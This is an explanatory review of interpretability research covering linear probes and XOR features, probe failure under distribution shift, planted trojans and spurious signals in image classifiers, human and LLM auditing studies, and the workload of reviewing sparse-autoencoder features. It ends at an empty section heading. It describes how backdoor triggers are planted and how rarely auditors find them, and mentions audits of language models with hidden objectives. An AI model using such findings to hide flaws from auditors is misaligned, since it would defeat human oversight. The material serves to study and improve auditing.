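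As with any probe, these results do not show that the model used the XORs. Marks deliberately used a weaker definition of "represents" than usual, which required only an accurate probe. The XOR of "contains 'not'" and "is true" is also less arbitrary than it looks. It amounts to whether the city is in the country named, which a model presumably has to work out before judging the negated statement. The XORs with "Alice" are therefore better evidence for Marks's claim.

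Marks tested whether XORs appear by chance in any large network by shuffling the values within each block of LLaMA's weights. This destroyed what the model had learned but preserved many of the weights' general statistics. Marks concluded from the results that chance did not explain the XORs. One commenter called this a poor control because training may produce general-purpose representations from which a probe can read many functions, and a shuffled network would lack those representations for reasons unrelated to XOR.

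Other commenters noticed that some probes in the shuffled network scored below 50%, which should not happen on a balanced yes-or-no question. The probes had probably overfitted to their small sample. Suppose ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If the training set contains eight of these, including all five true ones, a probe may learn that "India" suggests a true statement. The two left for the test are both false, so the probe gets them wrong. With 5,120 activations per statement and only about 2,400 training statements, a probe could easily pick up coincidences like this.

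Marks reran the tests on 10,000 texts, each ending with a likely or unlikely next word, then "true" or "false", and finally "banana" or "shed". Marks said this was mostly to check that the scores below 50% would go away with more data. The rerun adds less evidence about XORs because the probes did worse than Marks expected even on the simple feature "contains 'true'", and Marks thought a proper test would need features that did not depend on single words.

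Another commenter ran a similar experiment on a different model with about 100,000 Amazon reviews. Probes for the name at the start and the review's sentiment were each more than 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached only 75%, and only in some layers. A probe that detects only OR would also be right 75% of the time if the four cases were equally common, because OR and XOR give the same answer in three of them, as the table above shows. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, commenters found accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and at one early stage of training. The large effect in LLaMA-2-13B may therefore depend on the model or on the short, uniform statements, as one commenter suspected.

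### Where the extra directions might come from

If the XORs are real but useless, the network may produce them as a side effect. Marks preferred the explanation that models compute many useful conjunctions, which a probe can use to read the XORs. For example, a model might combine "first name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan" into a feature for the basketball player. If that feature has its own direction, a probe can read the XOR of the two names by adding the name features and subtracting twice the player feature, as in *a* + *b* − 2*c* above. There is no obvious feature that combines "Alice" and "not", but many other features might each be weakly related to that conjunction, and a probe could add up their signals.

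Another suggestion was that the presence of one feature slightly disturbs the computation of another. Suppose the same part of the network helps to store both "Alice" and "not", and stores each a little less accurately when both are present. The direction for "Alice" will then be slightly different in negated statements. If this difference is systematic, a probe can use it to read the XOR, although the gap between the two groups should be small.

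A toy network in *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how a useful computation can make XORs readable. The network received 100 inputs, of which 3 were active at a time, and had to output the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs using only 1,000 neurons. Newgas found that each neuron multiplied every input by one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, and that the choice between them looked random.

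For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Group A gives both inputs the positive weight, and group C gives both the negative weight. Group B₁ gives one input the positive weight and the other the negative weight, and group B₂ does the reverse. If we ignore the other inputs and add a constant of 0.05, the neurons in group A have activations of 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25 for the four rows of the table. Those in group C have 0.05 in the first row and zero in the rest. The network's later weights can combine the groups as 4(*A* + *C* − *B*₁ − *B*₂), which gives exactly the AND. A different combination, (20/3)(*B*₁ + *B*₂) − (40/3)*C*, gives the XOR, even though nobody trained the network to compute it.

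Reading a single input from the same neurons takes weights of at most 4, compared with more than 13 for the XOR. Training methods for probes usually penalise large weights, so Newgas expects a probe to learn to read the single input when both would fit its training data. That would explain why probes often generalise even though XORs are readable, but Newgas notes that the opposite can happen under some penalties.

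In the toy network, every neuron contributed to all 4,950 outputs, so no neuron belonged to a particular pair. This remained true even when Newgas gave the network enough neurons to devote one to each pair. Real networks are far more complicated, but an analyst who looks for "the neuron for invoices on a Monday" may be looking for something that training is unlikely to produce.

### What an XOR does to a linear probe

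Marks was worried about XORs because they give probes a new way to fail. Suppose an analyst trains a probe for feature A on examples where feature B is always false. In these examples, "A XOR B" is true exactly when A is true, so the probe could learn either one. When B is true, "A XOR B" is true exactly when A is false, so a probe that had learned the XOR would give the wrong answer.

To see how much harm this does, write true as +1 and false as −1, and let *a*, *b* and *x* be the values of A, B and their XOR. Suppose the network stores them along three directions *u*, *v* and *w* of length one, all at right angles. If the XOR's direction has relative salience *s*, meaning that the activations move *s* times as far along it as along A's, the activations are

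*h* = *a* *u* + *b* *v* + *s* *x* *w*

As in the contests between features in the previous section, the probe's direction is roughly the difference between the averages of its two training categories. B does not vary, so its direction drops out. What remains is proportional to *u* + *s* *w*. The probe's score for an input is therefore *a* + *s*² *x*. In training, *x* = *a*, and the score is *a*(1 + *s*²). When B is true, *x* = −*a*, and the score is *a*(1 − *s*²). The margin shrinks by the factor

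(1 − *s*²) / (1 + *s*²)

If the two directions are equally salient, *s* = 1 and the margin is zero, so the probe does no better than chance. If *s* = 0.5, the factor is 0.6, and the probe still gives the right answer without noise but makes more mistakes with it. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the training examples lie on average 2.8 standard deviations from the boundary. The probe then misclassifies about 0.3% of them. Multiplying the distance by 0.6 reduces it to 1.68 standard deviations and raises the error rate to nearly 5%. If *s* is greater than 1, the factor is negative and the probe gets most answers wrong.

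Even faint XORs could add up. If *k* background features are constant in training, and the XOR of each with A has relative salience *s*, the same algebra gives a factor of (1 − *ks*²)/(1 + *ks*²) when all of them change. With *s* = 0.1, a single change hardly matters, but 100 simultaneous changes would reduce the probe to chance. So many relevant features would rarely be constant in training and then all change, which may be why probes do not usually fail this badly.

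Marks's own results are consistent with some XORs being much more salient than others. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The first component separated statements with "not" from the rest, and the third separated the "Alice" statements. The XOR of the two became visible only from the sixth component onwards. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, so the XOR of truth and "Alice" did little harm. A truth probe trained on statements without "not" transferred much worse to negated ones.

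### Later tests with negated statements

Several later papers also studied negation. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) analysed differences between Llama-2's activations for statements about cities and found three directions at right angles to each other. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated statements by whether the city was in the named country, ignoring any "not", and the third separated negated statements from the rest. Each of these features is the XOR of the other two, or the opposite of that XOR, so this is the arrangement the argument about probes assumes.

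In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated statements. They measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements without "not". But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, meaning that they almost always gave true statements lower scores than false ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

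Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions. A general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-dependent direction also separates them, but its sign flips for negated statements, so it behaves like the XOR of truth and negation. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, and the general one for about 0.1. Since *s*² is the ratio of the two variances, the formula above gives a factor of about −0.6, which predicts the reversal. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about a third of the variance, and the formula predicts chance. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more of it than the polarity-dependent one. The formula is only approximate here, because the researchers trained their probes with a different method and the two directions may not be at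 right angles.

The experiment shows that this failure occurs with natural features and ordinary probes. But it also supports Shah's remark that some XORs are best treated as basic. In the early layers, the model has apparently worked out whether Paris is in France but has not yet combined this with "not". Truth is the derived feature there, though it becomes the more salient one in later layers. An analyst asking which of two features is basic may therefore get different answers from different layers.

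Negation is also an unusually favourable case for finding a strong XOR, because the model needs it to understand the sentence. These studies give little evidence about combinations such as "Alice" and "not". Poulis and colleagues tested one less meaningful change by putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. Probes trained on the statements alone then did much worse in certain layers, even on simple facts. The question was always absent in training, just as B was constant in the argument above, but the experiment did not establish that an XOR caused the drop.

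### Counting the combinations

Nobody can inspect every combination of features in a large model. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples. A reviewer who spent one second on each pair would need about 16,000 years. Each pair also allows ten rules that depend on both features: four conjunctions (such as "an invoice, but not on a Monday"), the four opposites of those, XOR and its opposite.

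The number of combinations grows even faster if XORs can combine with one another. Marks pointed out that if a network represented the XOR of *any* two features it represents, it would represent B XOR C, and therefore also A XOR (B XOR C), and so on. Every group of features has one such multi-way XOR, which is true when an odd number of its members are present. *N* features have about 2ᴺ groups, so 20 features would give about a million XORs and 40 about a trillion.

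No real network could make all of these available to a linear probe. A commenter on Marks's post proved this with a matrix theorem, which implies that reading every multi-way XOR of *n* independent features takes about 2^(*n*/2) dimensions. A layer of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 features. The claim that models represent XORs of arbitrary features therefore cannot be true in its strongest form. Another commenter suggested that only very salient features form readable XORs with many others, which would also limit the number.

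The limit for pairs is much less strict. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough for a network to store *m* features in a form that linear probes can read, where *k* is how many features are present at once. The number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of *m*, so *m* can be very large. Suppose that there are a million features and 10 are present at a time. Those 10 form 45 pairs, so storing every pairwise conjunction as a separate feature means replacing *k* = 10 with 45 and *m* = 1 million with 5 × 10¹¹. By the same formula, about 40 times as many dimensions would be enough for half a million times as many features. This result shows only what is possible, and a trained network may store far fewer conjunctions, but an auditor cannot assume that the model has no room for them.

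Rare combinations are also hard to find by testing. If two features each occur independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in one input out of 10,000, and three such features occur together in one out of a million. A held-out test of 10,000 examples would contain about one case of any particular pair. XOR and OR differ only when both features are present, so with features this rare, it is hard to use ordinary data to distinguish a sound rule based on "either" from a strange one based on "exactly one". Marks's experiments could distinguish them because each feature was present in half of the statements.

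Most of these combinations are harmless because the network either does not represent them or does not use them. The count is an upper limit on what a reviewer might have to check, and it explains why tools that search for interactions have to choose which to examine.

### Can training data rule them out?

Shah and Marks agreed that XORs were often readable but drew different conclusions. Shah expected derived features to be less salient than basic ones, whatever had produced them. If they are side effects, the effect should fade as more features are involved, so XORs of two features would be common and XORs of five would be rare or absent. If the model computes them because they are useful, it should still give basic features more resources, such as larger weights, because those reduce its errors more. Shah also pointed out that a probe can learn part of an XOR direction and still classify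 everything correctly, as happens for *s* = 0.5 in the calculation above.

Marks was not fully convinced by the argument from usefulness. The XORs of two features in the experiments already seemed useless, so uselessness could not explain why XORs of three would be missing. A model might compute many XORs in advance because it does not yet know which it will need, but it would then need some way to avoid computing XORs of XORs. Marks thought that if models did distinguish basic features, researchers could use that distinction to find them. Shah replied that large weights would be enough, without the model keeping track of anything else, but agreed that this might be a way to tell basic features from derived ones.

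Shah and Marks also disagreed about whether the problem was new. Shah considered it an ordinary spurious correlation between A and "A XOR B", and compared it to an agent trained in a simple simulated world that almost always contains monsters. The agent learns to collect shields and keeps collecting them when there are no monsters. Marks replied that the shields themselves had been correlated with a high score, so a developer could fix the problem by changing the training data to make shields no longer helpful. With XORs, Marks argued, the problem could arise even when no basic features were correlated.

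Marks accepted that one could describe both cases as spurious correlations, but thought the practical difference was large. A developer can deal with a suspected feature by varying it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), for example, presents each fact in four forms, true and false, with and without "not", so that truth and negation are independent in the data. Covering every combination of 20 yes-or-no features would take about a million forms. Varying a feature occasionally is not enough either, because if B is true in 1% of the examples, A and "A XOR B" still agree on the other 99%. Marks saw no practical way to balance a dataset against arbitrary functions of features that nobody had thought of. The remaining options were to hope that most of these functions were not salient enough to matter, or to find a new way to deal with them.

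Shah also expected strange XORs to mostly have low salience, and Marks came to think, without being certain, that they were probably not a major concern in practice. For an auditor, it matters a great deal whether the combinations a model has been trained to use also have low salience. This is plausible for an XOR that appears as a side effect, but much less certain for a conjunction that reduced the model's training error. In the fine-tuning contests, a small planted mark could decide an answer while barely changing the average activations.

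## How well do people find a flaw they have not been told to look for?

An auditor who has not been told about a planted mark has to notice its influence among everything else the network does. Researchers test this by planting known flaws in models and asking people to judge the models or find the flaw. Most of these experiments use a shortcut or planted trigger that consists of a single feature, and only a few use combinations of features.

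### Building a model with a known flaw

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest controlled test of whether an engineer who receives a finished network could discover a shortcut that nobody had mentioned. In its example, the network detects arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images.

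The researchers used three tasks: judging a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three signals in the training images: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Each signal appeared in only one class. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the tag was a perfect sign of "pre-puberty" in the training data.

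A network trained on such images might still ignore the tag, so the researchers checked with a "spurious score". They took images without the signal that the network assigned to some other class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the class it was tied to. If *f* is the network, *c* the signal and *j* the class, the score is

P( *f*(*x* with *c* added) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

If pasting the tag onto 100 X-rays of older children changes the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network flawed if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Anyone who suspects the tag could run this check in a few minutes, but the experiment studies people who have no reason to suspect it.

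### What three kinds of explanation can reveal

Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of "post hoc" explanation, which are methods applied to a network after training. One kind, feature attribution, produces a heatmap of the image in which the brightest pixels supposedly matter most to the network's answer. SmoothGrad, for instance, measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score of a class, and averages the result over noisy copies of the image.

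To judge the heatmaps without human viewers, the researchers compared pairs of them on a scale of visual similarity. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three main comparisons:

- For a known signal, they compared the flawed network's heatmap of an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
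- For an unknown signal, they compared the flawed and normal networks' heatmaps of an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because the heatmap gives no hint that anything is wrong.
- For false alarms, they compared the two networks' heatmaps of an image containing the signal. A high value is again bad, because the normal network then looks as guilty as the flawed one.

The values for the hand X-rays include these, where guided backpropagation is another way of making heatmaps:

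| Comparison | Tag, SmoothGrad | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, SmoothGrad | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps pick out the tag fairly well when the viewer has a tagged image, but they fail to pick out the blur even in a blurred image. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown signal, but the evidence for this is less clear. SmoothGrad's heatmaps for the flawed and normal networks had a similarity of 0.39, which is weak by their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. This would help only an auditor who had both networks, and even then a difference between two heatmaps of an untagged hand would not point to a tag.

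The second kind of explanation, TCAV, tests a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept and fits a linear probe to find the concept's direction. TCAV then measures how sensitive a class's score is to movement in this direction. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the flawed network relied on it, but the method worked less well for the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, the flawed and normal networks did not differ significantly for any of the signals, so a radiologist who tested every relevant part of the hand would have seen no sign of the flaw.

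The third kind ranks the training images by their influence on the network's answer to a given test image. If the test image has a tag, the top-ranked training images tend to have tags too, so the user has to pick a tagged image and then notice what the others have in common. One standard measure of quality is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image. This measure was misleading because it rose when the network relied on the planted signal.

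Some methods try to propose concepts automatically so that the user doesn't have to guess them. Adebayo and colleagues tested one that cuts images into segments and treats the segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred people, with and without a warning

The researchers then gave the explanations to 200 people and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before, and 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners. One group knew in advance about possible spurious signals and the other, the blinded group, did not. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, as a control. These were the median ratings:

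| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, warned | Flawed model, blinded | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the blinded groups conclusively rejected the flawed model. Among people who were warned, only those who used TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. Those with heatmaps stayed at 3, although they had been told what kind of flaw to look for.

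The explanations were still of some use to the blinded participants. Their median rating of the flawed model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three. With heatmaps and TCAV, this was one point below their rating of the normal model, so they may have sensed that something was wrong. With influential training images, they also gave the normal model a 3, which looks more like general doubt than detection.

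The warning also seems to have made people more suspicious in general. With TCAV, it lowered the median by one point for both the flawed model and the normal one, so the gap between them stayed the same. The success of the warned TCAV group may therefore be partly due to lower trust as well as better detection, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. Participants also judged only what the researchers showed them, whereas a professional auditor could edit images and rerun the network.

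### Finding triggers that are absent from the data

These explanations can only help if the signal appears in an image that the auditor already has. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested feature synthesis tools, which do not need such an image. These tools construct a picture, or search for a natural one, that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. Auditors hope that the picture will resemble whatever causes the fault.

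The researchers planted 12 triggers, also known as trojans or backdoors, in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each trigger made the network give one particular wrong answer. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label any photograph "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the entire image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label any photograph containing one "cicada". To plant the triggers, the researchers altered or relabelled roughly one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style, and one in 1,500 for each object.

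They then ran nine synthesis tools on the network and showed the resulting pictures to 1,000 people. Each participant saw the pictures from one tool or from all nine, and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the average share of people who chose correctly.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
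| TABOR, a search for planted triggers | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Pictures of inner neurons, Fourier version | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Pictures of the output neuron, Fourier version | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Pictures of inner neurons, CPPN version | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Pictures of the output neuron, CPPN version | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries, one at a time | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
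| Feature-level adversaries from a trained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE, a search for natural images | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The Fourier and CPPN versions build up the picture differently. In the CPPN version, which worked better, pictures of the output neuron for the wrong answer helped people more than pictures of ten inner neurons that fed into it. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because networks usually recognise a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and because inner neurons also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger. An auditor who inspects a network neuron by neuron would face both difficulties.

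Stronger triggers were not always easier for people to find. The styles fooled the network on 82% to 100% of images, but people with all nine tools identified them less often than chance. The objects worked on only 31% to 43% of images, and people identified them most often. The comparison is not exact, because people chose among written words for the objects and among pictures for the other triggers. Still, it agrees with the results for background blur. People do badly when a signal is spread across the image without an outline, however much the network relies on it.

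Four of the triggers each worked on only one class of photograph, which makes them especially relevant to combinations. A green star made the network label a wallet as an orangutan, but the network learned to ignore the star elsewhere because the researchers also added it to other photographs without changing their labels. The flaw is therefore a combination of two ordinary features, "wallet" and "green star". Averaged over the nine tools, 24% of people identified the two patches of this kind, compared with 43% for the two patches that worked on any image. With only two patches in each group, the difference could easily come from the particular pictures.

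Finding a conjunction in practice would be harder than it was in these tests. When a trigger worked only on wallets, the researchers ran most of the tools on photographs of wallets, which gave the tools half of the combination in advance. The tools also started from the wrong answer, "orangutan", and participants picked from eight options that included the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

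### When a model's workings distract people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants could see exactly how the model worked because they saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

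The test cases included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and badly overprices the apartment because it doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Each weight looks reasonable, since more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. People can spot the mistake only if they consider the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms together.

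People who could see the weights of a two-input model were better at predicting its output. But in the first two experiments, those who could see the weights corrected the model's price for the strange apartment less than people who saw only predictions. For a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms, which had a real sale price, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

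The researchers suspected that the extra numbers kept people from noticing the odd layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price on their own before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In a fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Like the warned TCAV group, they did better once they knew where to look. They corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

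The participants were members of the public trying to price apartments, while the researchers were looking for failures. The researchers used the weights very successfully, designing the strange apartments after seeing how much the model added to the price for a bathroom. Access to a model's workings can therefore help someone who treats each weight as a source of possible test cases, even if it distracts someone who only has to accept or correct an answer.

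A more recent experiment used a rule that combined race and gender. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that every candidate would pass. The 83 participants reviewed eight candidates. Some saw only a profile, the prediction and basic facts about the model's origin, while others also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's scores or profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it showed which features the model used.

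People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other groups. Only three participants described the basis of the predictions even partly correctly, for example by naming race together with family income, and nobody gave the full rule. The researchers had deliberately left out the statistics that would have exposed the rule, and eight predictions are very few to infer it from, so the experiment is better evidence of misplaced trust than of how well a determined auditor would do.

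### Reading one's own reasons into a model

People also tend to assume that a model reasons as they would. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict the answers of a classifier trained on a biased set of husky and wolf pictures. People who rely on what they know about the animals will predict its answers badly, because the classifier has learned something else. *Sparks of Explainability* also reports that people who received uninformative explanations did worse than people who received none.

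Even an explanation that shows a model's flaw may not be enough for people to correct for it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. On their own, they were right about 73% of the time. When some of them used deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anybody aged 80 or over, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Heatmaps showed that the model was responding to signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but seeing the heatmaps did not help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy. The clinicians had the medical knowledge to recognise these signs as irrelevant. The result does not establish whether they misread the heatmaps or simply trusted the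 model.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) measured the gap between people's reading and a language model's actual process more directly. Levy and colleagues used two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and let the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick which of four earlier sentences a given sentence depended on.

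In one example, the problem is about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, without which the model would have started to plan what to calculate instead. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that repeats the sprint length, but removing it changes nothing, presumably because the problem still contains the number.

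Participants were right 29% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Nobody reached 50%, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference. The average score for one of the two models was 21%, which is below chance and suggests that people were following a plausible but mistaken explanation. On half of the questions, at least 50% of people chose the same answer, but that answer was correct only 40% of the time. Agreement among reviewers about why a model did something is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The test used simple school mathematics and sentences instead of internal features, so it concerns how people interpret a model rather than overfitting itself.

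### False alarms

An audit can also report a flaw that the model does not have. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, heatmaps often marked the planted signal even when the network did not use it. On dog pictures with a tag, the normal network's heatmaps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to the ideal heatmap for a network that relied entirely on the tag. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would probably reject a sound model.

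The trade-off between finding faults and raising false alarms also appears when a language model does the audit. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. They made 24 flawed copies and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit all 32 models three times each, using only the models' predictions. A third of the flawed copies underestimated the risk for patients who met two or three conditions at once, such as being over a certain age and having a particular symptom.

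GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It missed only three, so it must have found at least 21 of the 24 that involved a combination. But it also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass the threshold, while 15% of all checkable reports did not correspond to anything in the model. There were about 11 reports per audit, and six or seven of them would waste a reviewer's time.

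This is a much better result than people achieved in the other studies, but the task was easier in two ways. First, although the instructions did not mention planted flaws, the required format for reporting problems listed the three types that the researchers had planted. Second, there were only 25 inputs, which form 300 pairs and 2,300 triples, and each input had a name that a doctor would understand. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. Neither approach would extend easily to millions of unnamed internal features.

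### From image classifiers to language models

Analysts probably need a prior suspicion to find flaws in text models too, because TCAV and linear probes both require the user to supply a concept. The success rates from image studies will not apply to text, because similarity between heatmaps has no obvious counterpart there and nobody knows which textual shortcuts are as hard to see as a blurred background. Links between syntax and subject matter, such as those Shaib and colleagues reported, seem likely to be that hard to see, since readers rarely pay attention to syntax. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar test of heatmaps for text classifiers, in which the results depended on the task and the shortcut.

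There is little direct evidence of how well people find flaws they have not been told to look for. Teams of researchers have audited language models with hidden objectives, but many newer evaluations measure how much a tool helps an AI agent instead of a person. The behaviour in these evaluations is usually planted by narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether the tool's benefit extends to behaviour that arises naturally. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting spurious correlations is still a significant challenge for interpretability methods, and that SAEs have shown promise mainly when the spurious feature is simple.

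People can sometimes find a shortcut nobody told them about. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes one in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. The researchers noticed that one SAE feature separated the two quite well, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This had nothing to do with the content, so they looked at how the texts ended, and found that the AI's texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The shortcut was a single feature with an obvious description. The researchers could also have found it without the SAE, because an ordinary linear probe for AI writing also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

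## Can anyone check millions of features one at a time?

The researchers who found the punctuation shortcut had two kinds of text to compare, so they could look for SAE features that separated the two. An auditor without such a comparison would have to check the whole dictionary.

### The workload

SAE dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 entries, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking feature descriptions. Researchers who inspect entries by hand usually look at only about a hundred. Some dictionaries are much larger, such as the three that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a newer public collection, Gemma Scope 2, with dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models. In *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*,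 the part of the collection for one of those models, the largest dictionaries have about 1 million entries, although Google generally recommends those with 64,000 or 256,000. Covering every layer multiplies the total, so a model with 26 layers and 262,144 entries per layer would have about 6.8 million entries.

One minute per feature is a realistic pace. Three experts who tried Kim and colleagues' system averaged between 0.75 and 1.08 minutes for each single feature they judged. At one minute each and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need the following times:

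| Entries | Review time |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 273 hours, or about 7 weeks |
| 262,144 | 2.2 years |
| 1 million | 8.3 years |
| 34 million | 280 years |

A hundred reviewers could finish the largest dictionary in just under three years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. Careful judgements would take even longer. Kim and colleagues spent about eight hours preparing reference labels for 233 features, or about two minutes per feature, even with a language model's help.

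Reviewers could save time by skipping "dead" entries. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, 65% of the entries never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, and skipping them would cut the 280 years to about 98. But whether an entry looks dead depends on the sample. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) examined a dictionary of 131,000 entries for the language model Gemma 2 9B. About 15% of the entries never activated in 10 million tokens of web text, but only 1% never activated in text closer to the dictionary's own training data. A feature for one memorised passage might not activate in any sample that omits the passage, so reviewers who skip dead entries could miss this kind of overfitting.

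### Rare faults and false alarms

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer would have trouble because most features are presumably sound. Suppose that 100 features out of a million are overfit, and that a reviewer catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. The reviewer flags 95 overfit features and 9,999 sound ones, so less than 1% of the flags are right. In general, if *π* is the share of features that are overfit, *s* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

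*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

For half of the flags to be right, the reviewer could wrongly flag no more than about one sound feature in 10,000. If the reviewer makes more mistakes than that, somebody has to follow up the flags, and 10,094 flags at an hour each would take five working years.

A second reviewer with the same accuracy could check the flagged features. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would flag about 90 overfit features and 100 sound ones, a manageable list. But two people who read the same misleading description will probably make the same mistake, as readers in Levy and colleagues' experiment often agreed on a wrong answer. A 95% detection rate is also optimistic, since people in Casper and colleagues' experiment often missed the planted triggers even with every tool available.

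The figures improve a lot if the auditor can narrow the search first. Suppose a preliminary filter selects 1,000 features, including 50 of the 100 overfit ones. The same reviewer would then flag about 48 overfit features and 10 sound ones, so more than 80% of the flags would be right. However, nobody would examine the 50 overfit features that the filter missed.

### How a language model describes a feature

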